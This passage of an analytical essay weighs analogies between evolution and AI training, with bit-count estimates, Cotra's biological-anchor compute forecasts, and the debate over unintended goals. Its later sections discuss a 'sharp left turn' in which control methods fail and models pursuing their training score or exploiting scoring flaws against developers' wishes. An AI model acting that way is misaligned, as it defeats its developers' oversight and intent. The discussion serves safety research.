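In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that evolution found good hyperparameters and loss functions, while the equivalent of training the weights still happens within each lifetime. Byrnes made a similar proposal in 2021 in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, comparing the genome to the code for training and running a program that plays Pac-Man. In his analogy, learning during a lifetime corresponds to training the program, and an adult's thoughts and actions correspond to what the trained program does. Evolution corresponds to the engineers who wrote the code.

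Byrnes also explains why he expects people, not an automated search, to design learning algorithms. Automated search works best for things that take little compute to run but are very complicated, such as an image classifier, which runs in a fraction of a second but has to capture what trucks look like from every side. A learning algorithm can take weeks to run, yet it rests on a few simple principles, such as that things are often made of other things. This argument is about engineering. In biology, evolution was an automated search and did find a learning algorithm, so Byrnes's comparison concerns what evolution produced rather than how it worked.

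Byrnes mentions that the language model GPT-3 can, in a sense, learn from its input, an ability produced by an automated search (gradient descent). He sets this case aside because he doubts that this kind of learning is enough for human-level intelligence. It still complicates the comparison, because pre-training did produce something like a learning algorithm. Patel raised the same possibility with Karpathy. Pre-training resembles evolution if it teaches a model how to learn, but not if it provides knowledge.

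### A mixture, or no counterpart at all

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave the clearest statement of the in-between view in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei* (February 2026). He places pre-training "somewhere between the process of humans learning and the process of human evolution". A language model has more to learn than a human brain because it starts from random weights, while the brain starts with its regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs. Amodei lists the ways people adapt from slowest to fastest as evolution, long-term learning, short-term learning and immediate reaction. He places the stages of a language model between these, with in-context learning, for example, between long-term and short-term human learning.

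This proposal agrees with most of the evidence so far, but partly because it is vague. Amodei doesn't say where pre-training lies on the scale, so it is hard to think of a result that would prove him wrong.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, doubts that pre-training has any human counterpart. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), he said that it "tries to play the role of both" evolution and childhood but differs greatly from each. He said that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction as much data as a model and knows much less, but understands what they know more deeply.

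Sutskever also thinks evolution may provide something that pre-training doesn't. He recalled reading about a man who lost all emotion after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggests that evolution hard-coded the influence of emotions on a person's value function. A value function estimates how well things are going before the final outcome is known. A single case recalled from memory is weak evidence, but the suggestion fits Byrnes's idea of an inherited Steering Subsystem.

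Sutskever also compares old skills with new ones. Our ancestors had hundreds of millions of years to evolve good vision and movement, so people may inherit strong assumptions that help with both. Mathematics and programming are far too recent for that, yet people learn them reliably. He concludes that people are simply better at learning, whatever they inherit for particular skills. If he is right, much of what evolution provided is a learning method, as in the evolution-as-design view. But new skills can build on old abilities, as reading does on vision, so inherited assumptions may still contribute a lot.

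Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who won the 2024 Turing Award, goes further than Sutskever. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), he denies that pre-training gives a model any prior, meaning an initial belief about what is true or what works. He argues that a language model has no goal that could make one reply right and another wrong. He also denies that animals have anything like a phase of supervised training. He says that "squirrels don't go to school" and that infants wave their arms and see what happens.

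The first of these claims seems too strong, because pre-trained models learn many new tasks faster than untrained ones, as they would if pre-training gave them a useful prior. Sutton's point about goals is harder to answer, because pre-training on text doesn't give a model anything like hunger or pain.

Patel replied to the second claim with an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes so many steps that nobody could work them all out alone, so young hunters have to imitate their elders. Sutton accepted this but considered it a small addition to what people share with other animals. The example suggests that culture is another counterpart for pre-training. Text on the internet records knowledge that many generations have worked out, that isn't in anyone's DNA, and that no single person could discover in a lifetime.

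### Five tests

The table compares what evolution does with what each of the three views would lead one to expect.

| | Evolution | Evolution as pre-training | Evolution as design | In-between view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is passed on | Rules for wiring, learning and reward | Poor match: all the weights | Good match: code, without trained weights | Partial match: readiness to learn, mixed with facts |
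| How many bits | At most 63 to 83 MB, for the whole body | Poor match: about 10 TB | Fair match: perhaps 0.5 MB | Partial match: only the readiness to learn has to fit |
| From what data | The survival and reproduction of animals | Poor match: text by people | Fair match: results of earlier designs | Partial match: text reflects both human nature and what people have learned |
| Towards what objective | More offspring | Poor match: predicting the next token | Good match: performance after training | Partial match: brains also learn by predicting |
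| How much later learning changes | Little in burrowing, nearly everything in vocabulary | Good match for burrowing, poor for vocabulary | Poor match for burrowing, good for vocabulary | Good match: pre-training has already done part of a lifetime's learning |

The 0.5 MB figure is the earlier estimate for ten thousand lines of code. Evolution could have specified much more than that, but not nearly as much as a frontier model's weights contain.

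Evolution and pre-training have different objectives. Natural selection keeps a genome if animals that carry it leave offspring after a period of growth and learning, much as engineers keep an architecture if models that use it perform well after training. Both processes select a starting point by its later results. Pre-training instead scores each prediction immediately and changes the weights that produced it.

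The data also accumulate differently. Quintin Pope points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the animals of one generation collectively perform billions of learning steps, and the results are lost when they die. Human culture preserves some of these results, but Sutton notes that every child still has to learn about the world from scratch, whereas a digital mind could start as a copy of one that has already learned. Developers start from such a copy whenever they fine-tune a pre-trained model.

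The evolution-as-pre-training view does worst overall. The comparison in the last row can be quantified. If evolution is pre-training and a lifetime is fine-tuning, the later stage should be small compared with the earlier one in both biology and machine learning.

### How much fine-tuning adds

In models it is often tiny. Engineers commonly fine-tune with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Much of a network's work consists of multiplying lists of numbers by large matrices of weights. LoRA replaces each matrix *W* with

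*W*′ = *W* + γ*BA*,

where γ is a constant and *B* and *A* are much thinner matrices. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. In the smallest version, called rank 1, *B* is a single column and *A* a single row, so together they contain only 8,192.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reports that rank-1 adapters work as well as full fine-tuning for reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. A rank-1 adapter for a model with 8 billion weights has 3 million weights, less than 0.04% as many.

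So few are enough because the model receives little information in this kind of reinforcement learning. Each change to the weights depends only on the model's own response and its score, so only the score brings in information about what counts as a good answer. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, that is at most one bit per attempt, however long the response is. In one of the experiments, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, so it received at most about 320,000 bits, or 40 KB. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, made 5.3 million attempts, for a maximum of about 0.7 MB.

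Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) made the adapter smaller still in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their method combines fixed random matrices, weighted by a few trained numbers that many layers can share. Training only 13 numbers (26 bytes) with reinforcement learning raised the score of a model with 7.6 billion weights from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning with 13 numbers reached only 83%, and it generally needed adapters 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

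The model probably learned less than the jump to 91% suggests. In a different set-up, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before any training and 91.8% after training 13 numbers, so much of the jump may have come from adjusting to the format of the test. But the average over six tests, most of them harder, also rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, which is about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, which reached 55.2%.

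### How much a lifetime adds

For people, the proportions seem to be reversed. Nobody knows how much information a lifetime of learning stores in the brain, but two methods give rough estimates. If experience determined just one bit at each of 10¹⁴ synapses, the total would be 12.5 TB. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from memory experiments that a person retains about a billion bits over a lifetime, or 125 MB, though his method leaves out much of what people learn about seeing and moving.

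| | Earlier stage | Later learning | Later learning relative to earlier stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 13 trained numbers | 15 GB | 26 bytes | 1/590,000,000 |
| Model with a rank-1 adapter | 16 GB | 6 MB | 1/2,700 |
| Person, from memory experiments | 63 to 83 MB | 125 MB | 1.5 to 2 |
| Person, one bit per synapse | 63 to 83 MB | 12.5 TB | 150,000 to 200,000 |

The two estimates of how much people learn in a lifetime differ by a factor of 100,000, but even the lower one is more than the constrained DNA can hold. Lifetime learning therefore doesn't look much like fine-tuning, since it adds more information than was there before.

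### Where counting bits misleads

How large an adapter needs to be depends on how much there is to learn. Thinking Machines found that small adapters fall behind when the training data exceed their capacity, and that LoRA does worse than full training in conditions that resemble pre-training. Small adapters work for fine-tuning in practice because developers usually fine-tune on little data, or on data with little new information.

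A fairer comparison would use a model fine-tuned on everything a person hears and reads while growing up, which Patel estimates at about 200 million tokens. Thinking Machines puts the information in typical text at about one bit per token for a good model, and cites research showing that networks can store about two bits per weight. Memorising all 200 million tokens would therefore take an adapter of about 100 million weights. This is more than 30 times the size of the rank-1 adapter, but only about 1% of an 8-billion-weight model. The reversal remains, though it is less extreme than it looks from the 26-byte figure.

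An adapter is also meaningless without the model it modifies. It is a short description of the new weights *given* the old ones, just as the genome is a short description of a brain given a cell and an environment. A short description can have large effects. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge needed for the mathematics problems, and that training changed only its style, for instance by making it write longer answers. In their experiments, Qwen models, whose pre-training data may have included similar problems, needed about a tenth as many trained numbers as Llama models.

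Storage space can be an especially poor guide to information. Patel compared how much storage the model Llama 3 uses per token in pre-training and in context. Its 70 billion weights were trained on 15 trillion tokens, which works out to about 0.07 bits per token. When the model reads its current input, it stores about 320 KB per token, 35 million times as much. Patel wondered whether this could explain why models seem so much more intelligent when they learn in context. But with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, one token carries at most 17 bits, so nearly all of the 320 KB consists of results the model has calculated from the text and its own weights.

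Storage per token also varies between models. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for GPT-4, roughly forty times Patel's figure for Llama 3.

The limit of one bit per attempt applies only to certain algorithms. Thinking Machines notes that a learner that also predicted its observations could get much more from each attempt. People clearly learn more than one bit at a time. In an essay on reinforcement learning, Patel gives the example of an entrepreneur starting another company, who learned far more from running her last one than the single bit of whether it succeeded. This is another reason to doubt that learning during a lifetime corresponds to the reinforcement learning stage of current models.

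### The defence from function

A defender of the evolution-as-pre-training view can accept that the two differ in storage, data and objective, and still argue that both provide a starting point from which later learning can succeed. This is the strongest version of the view, and the part of Karpathy's position that remains after his exchange with Patel.

Patel shows with a simple calculation why a starting point matters so much. Suppose the model has a probability *p* of giving the right answer. If it is told the answer, it learns −log₂ *p* bits. If it is told only whether its own answer was right, it learns on average

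−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. When *p* is one half, both formulas give one bit. An untrained model that has to guess one token out of 100,000 would learn 16.6 bits from being told the answer, but only about 0.00018 bits from hearing whether its guess was right. It would need more than 5,000 guesses to gain a single bit, and longer answers would be hopeless. Pre-training raises *p* until reinforcement learning becomes practical.

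Karpathy told Patel that at OpenAI he worked on a program meant to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse, but it got rewards too rarely to learn anything. Developers now train similar agents successfully by starting with a language model. Animals presumably also need some ability to start with. A foal that moved its legs at random might never take a step, and then it would have no successful steps to learn from.

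The functional comparison is therefore right about the cold start but works less well for the rest of what evolution provides. Evolution equips a newborn with drives, reflexes and a way of learning but hardly any facts, whereas pre-training gives a model an enormous number of facts but no drives. Engineers therefore have to supply the reward function separately. The starting points also differ in how much they help. In the experiments described earlier, pre-training on other material reduced the data needed to learn a missing skill only three- or fourfold.

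Karpathy distinguishes the knowledge a model gains in pre-training from the circuits it develops for skills such as in-context learning. He thinks models rely too much on the knowledge, and he would like to remove much of it and keep what he calls the "cognitive core". Only the circuits resemble what evolution gives a newborn, since people learn that kind of knowledge during their lives. Karpathy's detailed comparison is therefore very close to the in-between view.

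The defence is also weak because many things provide a useful starting point. Childhood provides one for a teenager learning to drive, and training on cellular automata provided one for Lee and colleagues' language models. If a shared purpose is enough, all of them count as pre-training. The comparison is then true, but we can't infer from it how much data evolution used, what form its results take, or how much a newborn already knows.

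### Where reinforcement learning belongs

All the two-stage comparisons have trouble with reinforcement learning, which has grown from a small final step into a major part of training. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that developers now spend more computing power on it than on pre-training, although he was relying on what people said on Twitter. Amodei told Patel that the gains from reinforcement learning follow the same kind of trend as those from pre-training. He also sees the data broadening in the same way. The first GPT model learned from a narrow range of text and generalised poorly, while its successor learned from a broad sample of the internet and did much better. Reinforcement learning has expanded from mathematics competitions to programming and many other tasks.

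If pre-training is evolution, reinforcement learning should be part of a model's lifetime. But this lifetime would consist of millions of separate attempts at set problems, and it would end before anyone used the model. Learning in context, from a user's documents or the model's own mistakes, would then need a separate stage. Amodei avoids the problem by placing reinforcement learning in the same middle region as pre-training. Patel also plays down the difference between the two. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he describes reinforcement learning as a way of generating data, in which the model makes many attempts, a checker finds the good ones, and the model learns to predict them much as it learned to predict text.

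Which stage is larger depends on whether one measures computation or information. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of computation per bit of information, because the model may have to write tens of thousands of tokens before it receives one score. It could therefore use most of the computation in training and still add less than a megabyte of information about which answers are right.

In some ways, reinforcement learning resembles evolution more than pre-training does. Zador describes evolution as a kind of reinforcement algorithm in which the reward is the number of offspring. An animal's whole life, like a model's whole attempt, receives a single score that doesn't show which actions were responsible. The scores also provide similar amounts of information. Under Worden's limit, a species with four offspring per couple can gain at most one bit per generation, and a model can gain at most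 one bit from each attempt scored as right or wrong.

Reinforcement learning also resembles natural selection in building on what already exists. Patel argues that it mostly strengthens abilities the pre-trained model already has, because a model that never succeeds gets no useful signal. Natural selection can likewise favour only variants already in the population, although mutation keeps producing new ones. The two processes differ in what is passed on, since reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights directly and keeps the result. Still, the resemblance makes it harder to match evolution to the first stage of training and a lifetime to the second, because the stage with the more evolution-like feedback comes last.

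## Two arguments that depend on the comparison: compute forecasts and unintended goals

People also use evolution to make predictions about AI. One well-known forecast of how much computation AI training will need is based on how much evolution or childhood needed. Others argue that training may give AI systems goals that nobody intended, because natural selection did something similar to humans. Both arguments include a step that works only on some views of evolution.

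### Anchoring a forecast to biology

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" model, roughly one that would make the economy grow ten times as fast, with the algorithms of 2020. The report grew out of discussions with Dario Amodei and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, though the conclusions were her own. Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and tried to estimate how much computation went into producing one, which depends on what counts as the brain's training.

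The *lifetime anchor* counts only the computation a brain does while growing up. Cotra estimated that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations (steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication) a second. A person takes about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, to become fully productive, which gives 10²⁴ operations. She expected engineers to need more than this, so she multiplied it by a thousand, partly because models already needed far more data than people, and partly because babies may be born with assumptions about faces, objects and language that a model would have to acquire. She then reduced the probability of amounts that companies could already afford, since nobody had yet trained a transformative model. This raised her median to 10²⁸.

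For the *evolution anchor*, everything since the first neurons counts, a period of about 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra took a nematode worm as the average ancestor, with 10⁴ operations a second, and assumed that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. The total is

10¹⁶ × 10⁴ × 10²¹ = 10⁴¹ operations.

The *genome anchor* starts from the idea that evolution searched for a compact genome, not for each of the brain's connections. A model would then need only as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes, which Cotra put at 750 million. The cost of training is

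*F* × *H* × *D*,

where *F* is the number of operations per second of the model's experience, *H* is how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change improved the model, and *D* is how many such trials training requires. Cotra set *F* at 10¹⁶, ten times the brain's rate. She assumed that *H* is between one and 32 years, because evolution needed about a generation to find out which of two animals was the better learner. With *H* at five years and one trial per adjustable number, the cost is about 10³³ operations. Her own median, which allows for uncertainty in each term, is 3 × 10³³.

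Her other three anchors assume an ordinary network with about 3 × 10¹⁴ weights and differ in *H*, which is typically about half a minute for one, nine hours for another and a year for the third.

| Anchor | Median estimate (operations) | Cotra's probability | Estimate divided by 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 10 |
| Network, short trials | 10³¹ | 20% | 10,000 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 million |
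| Network, medium trials | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 30 million |
| Network, long trials | 10³⁸ | 15% | 100 billion |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 100 trillion |

(The remaining 10% is for the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. The last column compares each estimate with a training run of 10²⁷ operations, about the size of the largest in 2026.)

### What each anchor assumes about evolution

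The lifetime anchor fits the evolution-as-design view. If engineers have already done evolution's part, training only has to cover the learning that happens in childhood. The evolution anchor is based on a literal version of the evolution-as-pre-training view, in which training has to repeat evolution's whole search and is no more efficient at it. Someone can hold the pre-training view and still reject the figure of 10⁴¹, because gradient descent may search far more efficiently than mutation and selection.

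There are good reasons to think evolution used more computation than an efficient search would need. By Cotra's count, the world's animals perform about 10²⁵ operations a second, so a training run of 10²⁷ operations corresponds to less than two minutes of evolution. She also noted that training AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, used less computation than one second of evolution. By that comparison, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first tiny jellyfish-like animals. Natural populations are also much larger than an efficient search would need, and luck strongly affects which animals leave offspring.

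Cotra based the genome anchor on the whole genome, although she noted that a more careful version would account for how much of it concerns the brain. Counting only the constrained DNA would lower the estimate roughly tenfold. A more serious problem is that someone would have to design a network in which 750 million numbers specify 300 trillion weights. That is 400,000-fold compression, over a hundred times the best ratio that Shuvaev and colleagues reached on a video game. Cotra doubted that researchers could do this soon. She found it more plausible that the genome's size indicates how much of what a model learns requires long trials.

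Cotra also tested the genome anchor against mice, whose genome is about as long as ours. If the size of the genome determined the cost, training a model to pick up new video games as quickly as a person does should have cost only about $2 million in 2020. She estimated that an ordinary network would have cost about $200 million. Several groups had tried to train models that learn new skills quickly, but none had reached that level, and she counted this against the genome anchor.

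The compute estimate depends heavily on whether training has to find the genome's contents or the brain's. The genome anchor and the network anchor with long trials both assume that training must discover a fast learner by testing it over months or years. They differ mainly in how many numbers training has to find, which changes the estimate by a factor of about 30,000.

In *Bio Anchors*, the blogger Scott Alexander recounts that the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised Cotra's method but suggested that the right anchor for training lies somewhere between evolution and a human childhood. That hardly narrows the range, because the two are 17 orders of magnitude apart before any adjustments.

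### The forecast and the models of 2026

xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that the research group Epoch AI estimates took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. By mid-2026, Epoch AI's largest estimate was about 5 × 10²⁶, for Grok 4. *My picture of the present in AI*, a page on LessWrong, gives a rough figure of 1.3 × 10²⁷ for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, assuming that the chips ran for three months at 40% of their maximum speed.

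The largest training runs therefore use about a thousand times as much computation as Cotra's unadjusted figure for a human lifetime. They are still well below her other anchors, but those assume 2020 algorithms. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander reports that better algorithms have made computation about three times as effective each year, whereas Cotra expected a factor of about 1.3. Six years of threefold gains compound to 3⁶, or about 730. A run of 10²⁷ operations in 2026 would then be equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁹ operations with 2020 algorithms. That is 70 times the median for the lifetime anchor, a fourteenth of the median for the short-trials anchor, and about 1/4,000 of the median for the genome anchor.

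No model has yet made the economy grow ten times as fast, so the lifetime anchor now looks too low, at least by Cotra's economic test. But the economy may take years to reflect what models can already do. The results so far can't distinguish between the higher anchors.

Cotra's overall forecast had a median of about 2050, which Alexander considers roughly twenty years too late. He thinks the main error was underestimating algorithmic progress. When John Crox put newer figures into a later version of the model, it gave 2030. According to Alexander, the choice of anchors made little difference because the high and low ones cancel out. Keeping only the network anchor with medium trials would barely change the forecast.

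Fast progress also makes the anchors matter less. Computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, has grown 10.7-fold a year by the figures Alexander uses. Growth at that rate, if it could last that long, would cover the 13 orders of magnitude between Cotra's medians for the lifetime and evolution anchors in about 13 years. The 3.6-fold growth Cotra expected would take 23 years.

*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* objects that the amount of computation needed is the hard part of the forecast, and that Cotra's estimate of it was seriously wrong. The anchors cancel out only if a forecaster divides the probability among them as Cotra did. A forecaster who was sure that evolution had only done the design work would have predicted transformative AI much earlier than one who expected training to repeat evolution's search.

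### From reproduction to other goals

The argument about goals uses evolution as an example of training that went wrong from the trainer's point of view. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection favoured genes that led to more descendants.
2. The people it produced want food, sex, friends and status. Few of them want as many descendants as possible, and many use contraception.
3. Gradient descent also changes a system according to its results, without specifying what the system should want.
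4. A model trained to get high scores may therefore end up wanting something else that went along with high scores during training.
5. In new circumstances the two can come apart, as sex and reproduction did once people had contraception.

People draw both weaker and stronger conclusions from this. One participant in *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?*, an online discussion, says the original point was only that selecting for a result doesn't necessarily produce something that wants that result. Humans are an example, and one example is enough to establish this. The stronger conclusions, that trained models will probably have unintended goals or that these goals will be very far from the intended ones, also depend on gradient descent resembling natural selection in the relevant respects.

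The same discussion lists several resemblances. For example, a network often forgets an old task when it trains on a new one, and a species can lose organs it no longer needs. A critic replies that such matches are easy to find after the fact. The critic adds that a mutation can survive even if it leads to a very long chain of steps in the brain, whereas training a network favours computations with few steps. Someone who knows even a little about how networks learn should rely on that knowledge instead of evolution.

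### Pope's objection

Pope disputes the third step. Evolution shapes a learning process and the circuits that supply rewards, and a person's values then develop over a lifetime. Evolution doesn't adjust those values the way gradient descent adjusts a model's weights. Selection acts again only after that person has died or had children, and what they learned is not in their genes.

On this account, each modern person is a new training run on new data, not a system that evolution trained on the savannah and then moved to the city. Suppose all children inherit the same reward for sweet tastes. One grows up loving honey and another loving ice cream, but neither has a trained preference that went wrong in unfamiliar surroundings. Pope concludes that the human case shows only that the same learner behaves differently when trained on different data.

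This objection relies on the evolution-as-design view. It works well for values that people learn, but less well for instincts. Oldfield mice in a laboratory dig escape tunnels although no snake will ever come, so a behaviour that selection favoured in one environment can persist in another where it is useless. Similarly, the reward for sweetness evolved before sugar was cheap and now leads many people to eat too much of it. Evolution fixed a behaviour in the mice and a reward in humans, and both later stopped serving reproduction. People's values came after the reward.

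The closest parallel in AI would be engineers who reward something that only roughly matches what they want. Pope also rejects this version, in which programmers take evolution's place, because programmers choose training methods for very different reasons. We can't learn from evolution how careful engineers will be, but people already know from experience that good reward functions are difficult to write, so they can argue this without evolution.

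In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, Mowshowitz (2023) finds the idea of new training runs worrying. If a person's values depend on the details of their upbringing, a model's goals will depend on the details of its training, which developers keep changing as they build more capable systems. In reply, Pope agrees that training data and conditions determine what a model is like, and asks where else its goals could come from. They largely agree about the mechanism but disagree about how hard it will be to control.

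Pope's objection is also weaker if models keep learning while people use them, as *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* expects advanced systems to do. Such a model would be more like a person, because part of its training would happen after its developers had finished testing it.

### The sudden jump

Pope's essay is mainly about a related prediction, that an AI's abilities will suddenly become much more general and the methods that kept it under control will stop working at the same time. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares called this the "sharp left turn". Human history seems to offer a precedent, since people went from stone tools to spacecraft with very little change in their brains.

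Pope attributes this leap to culture, which passes on some of what people learn. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years, while evolution makes one. Even if culture passed on only one part in 10,000 of what people learned, it would have advanced about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

Pope thinks AI developers have no comparable reserve to release. They already put most of their computing power into training one large model and keep the result. To recreate the human situation, they would have to repeatedly give an inner learning process about a billion times more optimisation than the outer one and then delete what it had learned. Pope still thinks progress could become very fast if AI systems do AI research or find their own training data, but these would be new causes, which researchers can study directly.

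Mowshowitz replies that both of these causes look a lot like culture. An AI that improves the training of other AIs is doing what people do when they teach their children, and many fast copies of a capable researcher could speed up progress by orders of magnitude. Pope answers that a sharp left turn requires existing safeguards to fail, in addition to fast progress.

They also disagree about what counts as evidence. Suppose there may be a general tendency for learning systems to make sudden leaps. By Bayes' rule, the odds that this tendency exists change after the human leap as follows:

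new odds = old odds × *P*(leap | tendency) / *P*(leap | no tendency).

Pope reads Soares as assuming that the human leap would have been very unlikely without the tendency, which would make the fraction large. Pope thinks culture made the leap nearly certain with or without the tendency, in which case the fraction is about one and the odds stay the same.

Mowshowitz argues that if civilisation had taken millions of years of steady progress and people consciously tried to spread their genes, we would surely worry less about AI, so what actually happened must be some reason to worry more. Pope responds that such a world is close to impossible and would break nearly all his models of how learning systems gain abilities. They can both be right, because an expected observation may hardly change someone's mind even when the unlikely alternative would have changed it a great deal. For example, suppose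 culture alone gave humanity's sudden leap in ability a one-in-two chance, and a general tendency toward such leaps would have made it certain. Observing the leap would then double the odds that the tendency exists.

Mowshowitz accepts that an inevitable leap would not be evidence, but says most people don't find the mechanism obvious until they have seen the outcome. He also suggests that it may not matter much whether one cites evolution or the models that explain it. That seems right, because if culture caused the leap, the question is whether something could speed up AI's progress as culture sped up ours, and researchers can investigate that without settling what evolution resembles.

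### Unintended goals without evolution

If evolution resembles pre-training, the argument about unintended goals keeps its original form, because selection would have produced a nearly finished mind that now faces a new environment. But that view fits human learning poorly. If evolution is more like design, gradient descent is better compared to the way rewards shape a person during a lifetime, which Pope considers much more informative. Unintended goals are still possible under this comparison, since people come to value many things that merely accompanied a reward.

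On the in-between view, the argument about unintended goals applies best to reinforcement learning. A single score for a whole attempt, like an animal's number of offspring, doesn't show why it succeeded. If one model solves a problem because it wants to help and another because it wants a high score, both get the same reward, so the reward can't favour either motive. This follows from how the training works, and the comparison with evolution only illustrates it.

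In the reply to Mowshowitz, Pope describes another limit of training on scores. Developers can improve a model by scoring its outputs, training it on the best ones and repeating. This works for a long time in chess, because the rules always determine who won. In most other fields, Pope expects the scores to become a less accurate measure of how good an output is. Mowshowitz adds that the model would inherit any flaws in the scoring, and expects those flaws to grow with each round.

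Evolution is a poor guide to this kind of failure. Selection rewarded reproduction but produced people who mostly pursue other things, whereas a model trained in this way could pursue its score even where the score differs from what its developers want.

Training on many kinds of task might make this more likely, because seeking a high score works in all of them. Developers could test this by training copies of a model on narrower and broader sets of tasks and comparing how often each exploits flaws in the scoring.
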